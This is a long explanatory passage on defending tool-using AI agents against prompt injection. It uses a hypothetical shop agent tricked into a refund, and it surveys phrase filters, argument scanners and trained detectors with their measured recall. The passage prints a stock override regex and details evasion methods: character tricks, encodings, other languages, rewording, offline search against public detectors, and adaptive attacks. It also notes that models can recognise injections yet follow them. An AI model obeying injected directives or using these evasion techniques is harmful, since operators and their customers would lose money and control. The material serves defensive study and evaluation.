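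Budgets work well for limiting repetition, volume and spending, provided the limit stays fixed during the run. They do little to stop a single disastrous call that uses little of the budget. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and IT systems, treats budgets as one control among several, alongside independent checks and plans for undoing changes.

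The shop could assign 1,000 points to a database deletion, four times the budget for a ticket. The gate would block every deletion, even one requested by staff, no matter how much of the budget was left. The protection would come from somebody's decision that deletions are too dangerous for the agent, and removing the deletion tool would have the same effect.

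## How do string filters for injected directives work, and how much do they catch?

Unlike the trust and budget tests, a string filter examines the wording of retrieved text. It searches for fixed phrases and patterns typical of injected directives, and the gate becomes stricter when the filter finds a match. These filters catch most attacks that use stock phrases but miss many others. In published tests, their recall ranges from 1.7% to 97.8%.

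### Normalise, match, respond

The filter first normalises the text so that trivial formatting differences don't hide a phrase. Typical code converts it to lower case, reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters. The filter has to process everything the model will receive, which is often more than a person would see on screen. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a study of 1.2 billion web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues, who found about 70% of the injected instructions they identified in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

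The filter then compares the text with its list, which commonly includes phrases that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, markers that imitate a system message, and requests to call a tool by name. The coffee-machine shop could list `issue_refund`, for example, because customers have no reason to know the tool's name.

Most patterns are regular expressions, a notation that describes a whole set of similar strings. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, gives four of them in its *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. This is the first:

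```
ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions?
```

Each `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, and a question mark makes the item before it optional. The pattern matches the phrase with or without "all", and OWASP's code ignores capitalisation. The other three patterns match claims that the model is in "developer mode", the words "system override", and requests to reveal the prompt. The patterns match wording regardless of the writer's intent, so they also match a staff help page that begins "Ignore previous instructions for the 2023 model".

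OWASP adds a check for scrambled spellings of six words, including "delete" and "system". The code flags any word that has the same first and last letters as one of the six, and the same letters in between in any order. Correctly spelled words also meet these conditions, so the published code flags any text that contains "system". A customer who reported a fault in the machine's heating system would get a refusal. Excluding exact matches from the check would prevent this.

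If the injected directive in ticket 5512 contains a listed phrase, the code can drop the passage so that the agent can still answer the question about descaling. OWASP's example replaces only the matching phrase with "[FILTERED]", which would leave the refund request in the ticket. Dropping the whole paragraph removes the request, along with anything useful the customer wrote there.

The filter can also mark the context as untrusted, and the trust rule then determines whether the call is blocked. This changes nothing for tickets, which are already untrusted. It would help if someone used a stolen staff password to plant the directive in a help page, which the trust rule would otherwise accept. A match may lower a trust label, but a scan with no matches should never raise one, or an attacker could make a ticket trusted by avoiding the listed phrases.

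The strictest response to flagged text is to refuse high-impact calls while the text stays in the context, or to hold them for a person to review. OWASP's example code adds one point to a message's score for each of six words, including "password", "admin" and "bypass", and two points for each of three attack phrases. A message that reaches three points goes to a reviewer, so a customer's message about an admin password and a bypass valve would be sent for review.

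OWASP wrote this code for messages from an application's own users. For agents, it separately recommends removing common injection patterns from external content and validating the parameters of each tool call.

### Scanning the arguments of a call

The AEGIS gate, built by Yuan and colleagues, checks the arguments of a tool call against patterns. It first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. AEGIS treats a call with deeper nesting or more than 10,000 strings as suspicious, so an attacker can't hide a command beyond those limits.

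AEGIS then compares the extracted text with 22 patterns in seven categories. Seven patterns detect malicious database commands, three detect prompt-injection phrases, and the rest cover things like dangerous shell commands, password files and large transfers to outside addresses. AEGIS then checks the call against the operator's policies. It blocks calls that break a policy and holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while it waits for a person's decision.

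In Yuan and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and a planted directive makes the agent propose a database command that deletes the audit log. A scan of the tool call's arguments can recognise the deletion however the attacker phrased the directive, because the database accepts only commands in its own language, which has far fewer ways to write a deletion than English does.

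This advantage disappears when a harmful call has ordinary arguments, as the €180 refund does. Argument patterns also produce false alarms. AEGIS raised six in 500 harmless calls, all on database queries that used "OR" to combine two conditions, a technique attackers also use. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the affected tool and keeping the pattern for other tools.

### Why measured recall ranges from 1.7% to 97.8%

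Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, reports one of the lower recall figures, 14.1%, for a filter of 75 hand-written patterns, along with a precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attacks) of 99.2%. Corll attributes both figures to a test set of 524 texts in four languages, 248 of them attacks. On that set, a recall of 14.1% means the filter caught 35 attacks. Its precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so it could not be 99.2%. At least one figure must therefore be wrong or come from a different test set, but both suggest a filter that misses most attacks and is usually right when it flags something.

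Rai's pattern filter caught far more attacks and raised far more false alarms, flagging 68.8% of 311 attacks and 12.9% of 342 harmless records. Each record paired a user's question with a retrieved text. One language model wrote the records, a second labelled them independently, and Rai discarded those on which the two disagreed. The first model drew its attacks from a limited set of templates, some with stock override phrases, and the templates recur throughout the data by design. Such attacks are easier for a pattern list to catch than attacks written by many different people.

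Differences between lists can't explain the whole gap, because recall varies even more for a single list across test sets. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regular expressions in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam develops, on several public test sets. The table compares these results with the other two.

| Filter | Test set | Attacks | Recall | False-positive rate |
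|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | Texts in four languages | 248 | 14.1% | Not reported |
| Rai | Generated questions and retrieved texts | 311 | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Munirathinam | deepset, a collection of short prompts | 60 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Munirathinam | AgentDojo task texts | 35 | 48.6% | 11.3% |
| Munirathinam | InjecAgent tool results | 2,108 | 85.2% | No harmless texts |
| Munirathinam | LLMail-Inject, attack emails from a contest | 1,000 | 97.8% | No harmless texts |

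Munirathinam attributes the two extremes to wording. Most attacks in LLMail-Inject use the direct override phrases that the list targets, while most of those in deepset are paraphrases. Results from three other academic benchmarks, grouped by type of attack, showed the same pattern. The filter caught about 92% of attacks with an explicit override phrase and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain a giveaway such as an outside web address. It caught only about 37% of subtler directives, which look like ordinary requests. The directive in ticket 5512 could easily be one of these, since an honest customer might write "refund the €180 for this machine".

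A filter's overall recall is the average of its recall on each type of attack, weighted by how common the type is in the test set:

```
recall = share(override) * 0.92 + share(subtle) * 0.37

half override, half subtle:   0.5 * 0.92 + 0.5 * 0.37 = 64.5%
one in ten override:          0.1 * 0.92 + 0.9 * 0.37 = 42.5%
```

The same filter's recall would therefore rise by 22 percentage points if the mix of attacks changed. A recall figure is useful to an operator only if they face attacks like those in the test, and attackers who know about a filter have a reason to avoid stock phrases.

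Munirathinam also tested the tool on 50 business documents, such as emails, meeting notes and specifications, 30 of which contained a directive written to blend in with the tone of the surrounding text. The tool caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It found all 18 directives to leak data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 3 of 6 directives to override instructions and 1 of 6 to reveal the system prompt.

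This result is for the patterns combined with two other detectors. One looks for abrupt changes in writing style and, on its own, caught none of the 30 attacks. The other compares texts with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. Munirathinam doesn't separate its catches from those of the patterns, so the test doesn't show how many of the 22 the patterns would have caught alone. With only 30 attacks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

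False-positive rates vary with the text too. Prompt-shield's patterns flagged 3 of 339 texts in NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. They flagged 56 of 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent tasks, because many combined an action verb with an administrative term. An operator whose agent manages user accounts will probably get many more false alarms than one whose agent summarises news.

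### What happens when attacks are rare

Nearly half the records in Rai's test were attacks, so about 83% of the filter's alarms were correct. Real attacks are much rarer. Suppose an agent retrieves 10,000 passages and 10 of them contain an injected directive. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter would produce these results:

```
attacks caught  =    10 * 0.688  =    6.9
false alarms    = 9,990 * 0.129  =  1,289

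share of alarms that are correct = 6.9 / (6.9 + 1,289) = 0.5%
```

A reviewer would have to check nearly 190 alarms for each attack found. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.07%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be correct. A stricter list raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer attacks. If Corll's patterns wrongly flagged one of the 276 harmless texts in that test set, then at that rate they would raise about 36 false alarms in 10,000 passages and catch one or two of the ten attacks.

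Ten attacks in 10,000 passages may be higher than the real rate in ordinary browsing. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 100,000. The rate could be much higher in support tickets and incoming email, because an attacker can send a directive directly to the agent they want to hijack.

A gate that refuses calls because of flagged text has a further problem, since an agent often reads many passages before it acts. If each harmless passage has a 12.9% chance of a false alarm, and these chances are independent, then:

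```
chance of at least one false alarm in n passages = 1 - (1 - 0.129)^n

n = 1:   13%
n = 5:   50%
n = 10:  75%
```

After ten harmless passages, the gate would block three out of four legitimate refunds. The filter causes less trouble if the code scans each passage separately and drops only the matches, because the agent can still use the rest of the context.

### Quoting an attack and making one

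Many false alarms occur because the filter matches an attack phrase whether the text uses it to give an order or only mentions it. Security manuals, incident reports and articles about prompt injection often mention such phrases. If the shop's help page for teaching staff to recognise malicious tickets quotes an example, the filter will match the quotation, and the gate will then refuse refunds in every session in which the agent has read the page.

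Rai tested a closely related problem with 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, which is harmless in one text and an attack in the other. For example, an instruction to delete all previous output is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article. The pattern filter labelled both texts correctly in only 17.5% of pairs, while flipping a coin for each text would get both right in about 25%. A filter that matches the shared sentence flags both texts, and one that doesn't usually passes both, so a filter can get a pair right only if the surrounding words change the result.

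Trained detectors also struggle with quotations. Corll's classifier flagged 51.9% of a set of harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks.

The filter can't safely ignore phrases in quotation marks, because an attacker can type quotation marks too. The shop could instead exempt pages that only its security staff can edit, using the trust label rather than the wording. That would unblock the help page, but not a customer's ticket that quotes a suspicious email and asks whether it came from the shop.

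A string filter can miss harmful text that contains no instruction. Rai's patterns caught none of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark in which attackers plant false facts to make a model give wrong answers. Such a passage could still lead an agent to make a harmful tool call, for example by giving a false account number for a supplier.

### Reasons to keep a string filter

String filters need very little computing time. Corll's 75 patterns took less than a millisecond per text, while a small trained detector took a median of 49 milliseconds. The shop can therefore scan every ticket, page and tool result without a noticeable delay, and it has no separate model to maintain.

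The text that a regular expression inspects also can't change the expression's rules. Corll argues that the first check on every request should not be a model that the inspected text can influence, because such a model gives the attacker another target. Corll uses this argument to support a simple trained classifier, but it applies equally to fixed patterns. The same text always gets the same result, and a log can record exactly which pattern matched. If a pattern causes trouble, the operator can read it, see why, and change it.

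Filters are most useful for detecting and recording crude attacks. A customer who types a stock override phrase into a ticket may try again in different words, so the shop could have a person review that customer's next few refunds. Munirathinam's tool automates a version of this idea. In one test, ten texts from the same source scored 0.65, just below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The tool then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its next text, which scored 0.63, while a text from another source with the same score passed. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would stop an attacker who switches accounts.

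The shop could keep two lists. A match on a short list of phrases that almost never appear in honest tickets would hold the refund for a person to review, while a match on a longer list would only add a log entry. Finding no match on either list should not relax the trust rule. If one passage in 1,000 contains a directive, a clean result from Rai's filter lowers the chance to about one in 2,800. With the 14.1% recall that Corll reports, the chance falls only to about one in 1,160.

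## Why are string filters so easily evaded, and do trained detectors fix this?

A string filter checks a text's wording, but the model responds to its meaning, and an attacker can word the same instruction in an unlimited number of ways. Suppose an injected instruction has ten words or phrases, and each can be written in five ways that a model would understand equally well. That gives 5^10 versions, nearly ten million, even without changing the word order or adding a sentence. One regular expression can match thousands of versions, but the attacker needs only one that none of the filter's patterns match.

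*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates the attacker's aim, the wording that conveys it, and the effect on the software. In ticket 5512, the aim is a refund and the effect is always the call `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=180)`. The attacker can freely change only the wording. McHugh advises analysts to classify attacks by aim, because two attacks can have the same aim without sharing a single word.

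### The kinds of evasion

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, propose a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It has six classes, each based on one part of the text that an attacker can change while the request stays the same:

- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by presenting it as a step in the user's task.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, for example by imitating a system message.
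- Obfuscation makes the text harder for a check to recognise while the model can still understand it.
- Social engineering adds a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, for example by giving the model a role to play.
- Output coercion restricts the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

Phrase lists mostly cover stock versions of the first two classes. Attackers use obfuscation to evade these lists. Attacks in the other classes can evade them even when the attacker isn't trying to, because a plausible reason or a routine-sounding step can replace the listed phrase.

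Damianakis and Psounis also merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and had a language model label 8,663 of them. Only 252 of the 4,663 templates from benchmarks, about 5%, used obfuscation. A filter can therefore score well on public benchmarks without being tested on much disguised text. Attackers facing a live defence in the LLMail-Inject contest favoured classes of attack that are underrepresented in the benchmarks.

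The table lists the main ways past a phrase list.

| Kind of evasion | Why a pattern misses it | Can normalisation close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike, invisible or altered characters | The exact letters in the pattern are missing or interrupted | Mostly |
| Encoding | The text contains no ordinary words until someone decodes it | Only for encodings that the code recognises |
| Another language | The list has no entry for the foreign phrase | No |
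| Splitting across passages | No single passage contains the whole phrase | Only if the code joins the right pieces |
| Rewording | Different words carry the same meaning | No |
| False statement of fact | There is no directive to match | No |

A list can cover more languages, but somebody has to write and test the patterns for each one. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 38,675 attacked web pages, most of them with injections that a browsing agent had met on live websites. In 24.4% of cases, the injection shared no language with the page around it. Usually in those cases the injection was in English and the page was not, so an English phrase list would still have been the right one to use. An attacker can avoid that list by putting an injection in another language on an English page.

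Code that scans each passage separately misses a directive split across two tickets, but the model receives both tickets in one context and can combine the parts. Scanning the whole context at once helps only if the parts end up next to each other, and the code then again produces a single verdict for everything the agent has read.

Rewording is harder to stop because the agent's job includes understanding unusual phrasing. The shop wants its agent to help customers who write clumsily or never use the word "refund". The same ability lets the agent follow instructions worded in ways that no filter's list contains, and a more capable model can follow more of these instructions.

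PIAtlas classifies false claims as social engineering when they support an instruction, and it assumes that every injection contains an instruction. But a customer who falsely writes that a machine arrived broken hasn't given an instruction. An honest customer could write the same sentence, so no check of the wording can tell the false claim from a true one. That requires independent evidence, such as the warehouse's records.

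### How far normalisation goes

Character tricks are the easiest evasions to block because the number of characters is finite. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes rules for converting many variants of a letter to a single form. These rules don't convert identical-looking letters from other alphabets, so the filter needs a separate table for those. It also has to remove invisible characters before it searches for phrases.

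These steps can damage honest text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word, and removing accents changes the meaning of words in many languages. The shop can avoid the damage by normalising a copy for the filter and giving the model the original, but then the two receive different texts, and the model may still be able to read any character that the code handles wrongly. For a field such as an order number, it is safer to accept only letters and digits and pass the model exactly what the filter approved. The shop can't do that for the body of a ticket if its customers write in many languages.

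Encodings are a larger problem. Code can decode the common ones and repeat the process in case one encoding hides another. It can also treat text that is still encoded after several rounds as suspicious, much as AEGIS treats very deeply nested arguments. However, an attacker can invent an encoding and explain it to the model in the surrounding text. Normalisation code can't use an explanation written in ordinary prose to decode the rest.

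Even perfect normalisation would not change reworded phrases or false statements, because they are already in normal form. It still helps the shop, because an attacker can no longer reuse a stock phrase with a trivial disguise.

### An attacker who can test first

A string filter always gives the same result for the same text, so an attacker with a copy of its list can find a text that passes on their own computer and know that it will pass the deployed filter. The lists in open-source tools are public. Corll's filter took under a millisecond per text, so an attacker could test more than a thousand versions a second.

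High recall offers little protection against this. Suppose a filter catches 97.8% of an attacker's versions and that the results are independent of each other:

```
chance that at least one of n versions passes = 1 - 0.978^n

n = 1:     2%
n = 45:   63%
n = 100:  89%
```

The attacker also needs a version that the model will follow, so the real search takes longer. But the attacker can search in private and has to succeed only once, while the operator has to anticipate every form in advance. Keeping the list secret slows the search but doesn't end it, because a customer can still test the filter by submitting several tickets and seeing which ones lead to a refund.

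Munirathinam's patterns caught 97.8% of 1,000 emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, but they may have caught a much smaller share of the attacks that would have worked. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that contest and a similar one achieved their goal. If the 1,000 emails were typical, about 20 would have worked. The patterns missed 22 emails, which could include all of those 20. That is unlikely, but the 97.8% figure doesn't measure how many successful attacks the patterns caught.

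### The theoretical case against complete filters

Two groups of researchers have argued that no list of patterns can make a string filter complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic filters, which look for given patterns, from semantic filters, which assess meaning. A syntactic filter can always detect its patterns, but a text can contain none of them and still have a forbidden meaning. The researchers also show that semantic filters have limits.

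Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A text for a language model can contain a program or instructions that amount to one, so no filter can determine in every case whether the behaviour it describes is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text lengths, but point to virus detection as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice.

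Their other result covers texts of limited length but only concerns a model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer and that the recipient can undo it. If a text is forbidden, its transformed version must be forbidden too, because the recipient can recover the original:

```
x is forbidden  =>  g(x) is forbidden,
                    for every reversible g that the recipient can undo
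```

Any forbidden text can be transformed into any allowed text. For example, if the model and the recipient had agreed to swap "yes" and "no", an allowed "yes" would convey a forbidden "no". A filter that doesn't know which transformation is in use must therefore either allow every text or forbid every text.

The second assumption holds for only some of an agent's tools. `reply_to_customer` can satisfy it, because a malicious customer may know how to decode the message, so a filter on replies can't reliably stop a disguised secret. The result doesn't apply to checks on the arguments of `issue_refund`, because the payment software takes an order number and an amount and won't decode anything. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof also doesn't cover filters on incoming text.

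Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do address incoming text. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In outline, the construction works like this:

1. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between possible words.
2. The attacker's program replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a time-lock puzzle that conceals a harmful instruction. Its prompts look like innocent ones.
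3. A specially constructed model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell these prompts from innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that there are many possible innocent prompts and that the filter accepts nearly all of them, runs significantly faster than the model, and has no access to the model's internals during use. Ball and colleagues consider the speed condition realistic because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use that filter instead of the model. They prove two further versions that also cover slower filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

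The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that any commercial model solves puzzles hidden in word choices. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair reason to doubt anyone who promises a complete filter, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how many real attacks a filter will miss. A detector that caught 99% of them would be consistent with both groups' results. The theorem also doesn't apply to the trust rule, because that rule refuses a refund after any ticket, even an innocent one.

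### Trained detectors and altered text

A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from labelled examples to score text for injected instructions. The software flags any text that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Because the classifier learns from many examples instead of matching fixed phrases, it can recognise some wordings that nobody listed. Experiments are needed to measure how much real detectors miss.

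Early detectors were easy to fool. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, five on prompt injections and the sixth only on jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own safety rules. They altered 476 injections using twelve methods that changed characters and eight that changed influential words, mostly by replacing or misspelling them. The table shows the average share of altered injections that each detector classified as harmless.

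| Detector | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 14.76% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.32% | 95.18% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 2.76% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.26% | 67.87% |

ProtectAI's second version had largely fixed its weakness to altered characters, but it still missed two thirds of the injections with altered words. Prompt Guard was weaker against altered characters than altered words. A company that tested only one kind of alteration would have picked the detector that was weaker against the other.

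Attackers can use a public detector to prepare attacks on a private one. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, without a score, which should make it harder to attack. Hackett and colleagues used scores from ProtectAI v2, a detector anyone can download, to work out which words to change. This raised the success rate of seven of the eight word-changing methods against Azure Prompt Shield by about 1 to 10 percentage points.

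These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers began notifying the vendors in February 2024, and vendors have since replaced several of the detectors. The percentages also count texts that a detector let through even if a model would not have followed them.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors to see whether vendors' published scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent. The detectors ranged from a 2023 model to several released in 2026 for agents. Most earlier tests had used prompts or documents, but an agent's detector screens tool outputs, such as database records, lists and short confirmations.

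To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo without a language model or an attack. Liu then ran the same calls with attacks planted in the simulated data and counted any output that differed from its clean counterpart as injected. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and planted the attacks in the shop's product names. The third test set was BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted attacks.

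Attacks are rare, so the main measure is recall at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless texts. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which each detector would flag at least one output at its default threshold.

| Detector | Recall on BIPIA | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
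| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false alarms agreed more closely, at 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so an operator can learn more about false alarms from somebody else's test.

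Many false alarms had nothing to do with instructions. In one banking task, PIGuard gave a short confirmation that the user's password had been updated the highest possible score, 1.00. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. At the stricter 1% threshold, it still caught only 3.0% of injections.

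The training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in that benchmark's training half. Liu tested it only on attacks from the other half, but these came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email and table. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions used on τ-bench, though as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one, so training on an attack's wording didn't help once the surrounding text had changed.

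Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. A search for exact copies found no attack text shared between that training data and any of the three benchmarks. This is encouraging because it shows that a detector can recognise new attacks if it has learned from the right kind of input. However, an agent with unusual tools may produce outputs unlike anything in the training data. On BIPIA's emails, tables and code, Horizon-Labs missed more than 60% of the attacks.

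Some categories of attack got past most detectors. BIPIA includes instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next-best detector caught 39%, and none of the others that Liu analysed by category caught more than 20%. Missing a harmless request does little harm in itself, but these misses suggest that the detectors recognise certain kinds of request rather than whether someone other than the user is giving instructions.

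Liu also gave two general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the user's request and a tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something else. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs. On BIPIA, one caught only 1% of the directives that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu asked these models about actions, so a different question might have caught more.

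All the attacks in this study came from fixed benchmark templates. Liu describes the recall figures as upper bounds, because an attacker targeting a particular detector would evade it more often. The 1% thresholds also came from the harmless texts used in the test, which favours the detectors. These limits are a good reason for the shop to run its own agent's recorded tool outputs through a detector before buying it.

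### Large models as detectors

A much larger model might handle unfamiliar input better than small detectors do. Chen and colleagues asked recent commercial models to classify pages from BrowseSafe++. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless HTML pages and, judging by its accuracy, caught about 97% of the attacked ones. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4.0% but caught roughly 80%. Chen and colleagues also trained their own 0.8-billion-parameter detector, which caught about 98% of the attacked HTML pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the harmless ones.

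Both results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The small detector's training and test pages came from the same collection. An injection from a live website entered that collection only if an earlier classifier or one of 25 regular expressions had flagged the page, and three large models then agreed, by at least four votes in six, that the page contained an injection. An attack that all of these checks missed could not enter the collection, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

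Chen and colleagues also observed that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while working on a task. Because a model that can recognise an attack may still fail to resist it, an operator who uses a large model as a detector should run it as a separate check rather than rely on the agent to notice attacks while it works.

### Why ordinary test scores are too high

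*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a detector's score falls on a kind of data absent from its training data. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 harmless and malicious texts. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activations as input.

An ordinary test trains a detector on some texts from each dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin compared this with a stricter test that leaves a whole dataset out of training and then tests the detector on it. The results are given as AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

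| Model supplying the activations | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Using Llama's activations, the detector ranked the wrong text higher in 0.4% of pairs in the ordinary test and 8.8% in the strict one. It was also hard to predict how much worse the detector would do on any single dataset. On one collection of injections inside tool results, it caught 98.9% with Llama's activations and none with those of the smaller Qwen model.

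A plausible cause of the gap is that a detector learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the source datasets were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a detector could label their texts correctly just by identifying the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, removing 14 features that seemed to serve as shortcuts barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that those shortcuts caused the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it.

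Two ready-made detectors failed in opposite ways on the same data. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. A detector from the company deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. The strict test has no attacker who adapts to the detector, so it too tests detectors under fairly easy conditions.

### Detectors against an adaptive attacker

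In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. Attack success had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations. Four of the 12 were trained detectors: ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The researchers attacked the detectors with an automated search. A language model proposed changes to an injection, a program tried the result, and the detector's score and verdict guided the next round. An attack counted as successful only if the injection got past the detector and made the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In a separate contest, over 500 participants produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest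 setting.

PIGuard's result seems inconsistent with its 2.1% recall on AgentDojo in Liu's study. The detection threshold probably explains the difference. At its default setting, PIGuard caught about 73% of AgentDojo's injections in that study but also flagged at least one harmless output in 60% of tasks. Flagging so much leaves an attacker fewer texts that would evade it, so much of PIGuard's extra resistance may come from false alarms that an operator would not tolerate.

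Many of the successful injections read like ordinary business email, with nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector can't flag such texts without also flagging many more harmless ones, especially when it doesn't see their context. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

The 90% doesn't predict what would happen in a typical week at the shop, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources and access to the detector's scores. They were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it takes to break. Few people would go to that trouble for a €180 refund. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

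Adaptive attackers have also succeeded in other tests. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they examined, with success rates above 50%. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested recent agents with injections from their benchmark, revising them after each failed attempt, and reached an average success rate of 78.79%. Some of those attacks had succeeded on only a few percent of tasks in their original wording. However, the experiment measured whether agents obeyed the injections, not whether a separate detector would have flagged the revised text.

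Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, the two best detectors in Liu's study of the agent benchmarks, appeared after Nasr and colleagues had run their attacks. The detectors' high recall on fixed attacks is real progress, but earlier defences also had similar results before anyone seriously attacked them.

### What a match and a clean result justify

The value of a detector's verdict depends on its recall against the particular attacker. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains an injected directive and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages. The recall figures below are for Horizon-Labs and PIGuard on AgentDojo, followed by the highest recall a detector can achieve against an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time.

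| Recall | Chance of a directive after a match | Chance of a directive after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 82.2% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2.1% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 1,010 |

In the best case, a match makes a directive about 76 times as likely as before. That is a good reason to hold a refund until a person reviews it, although 12 of 13 held refunds would be harmless. A clean result from the same detector is reassuring only if the attacker hasn't adapted to it. If the attacker has, the chance of a directive stays close to 1 in 1,000, and the operator can't tell from the result whether the attacker has adapted.

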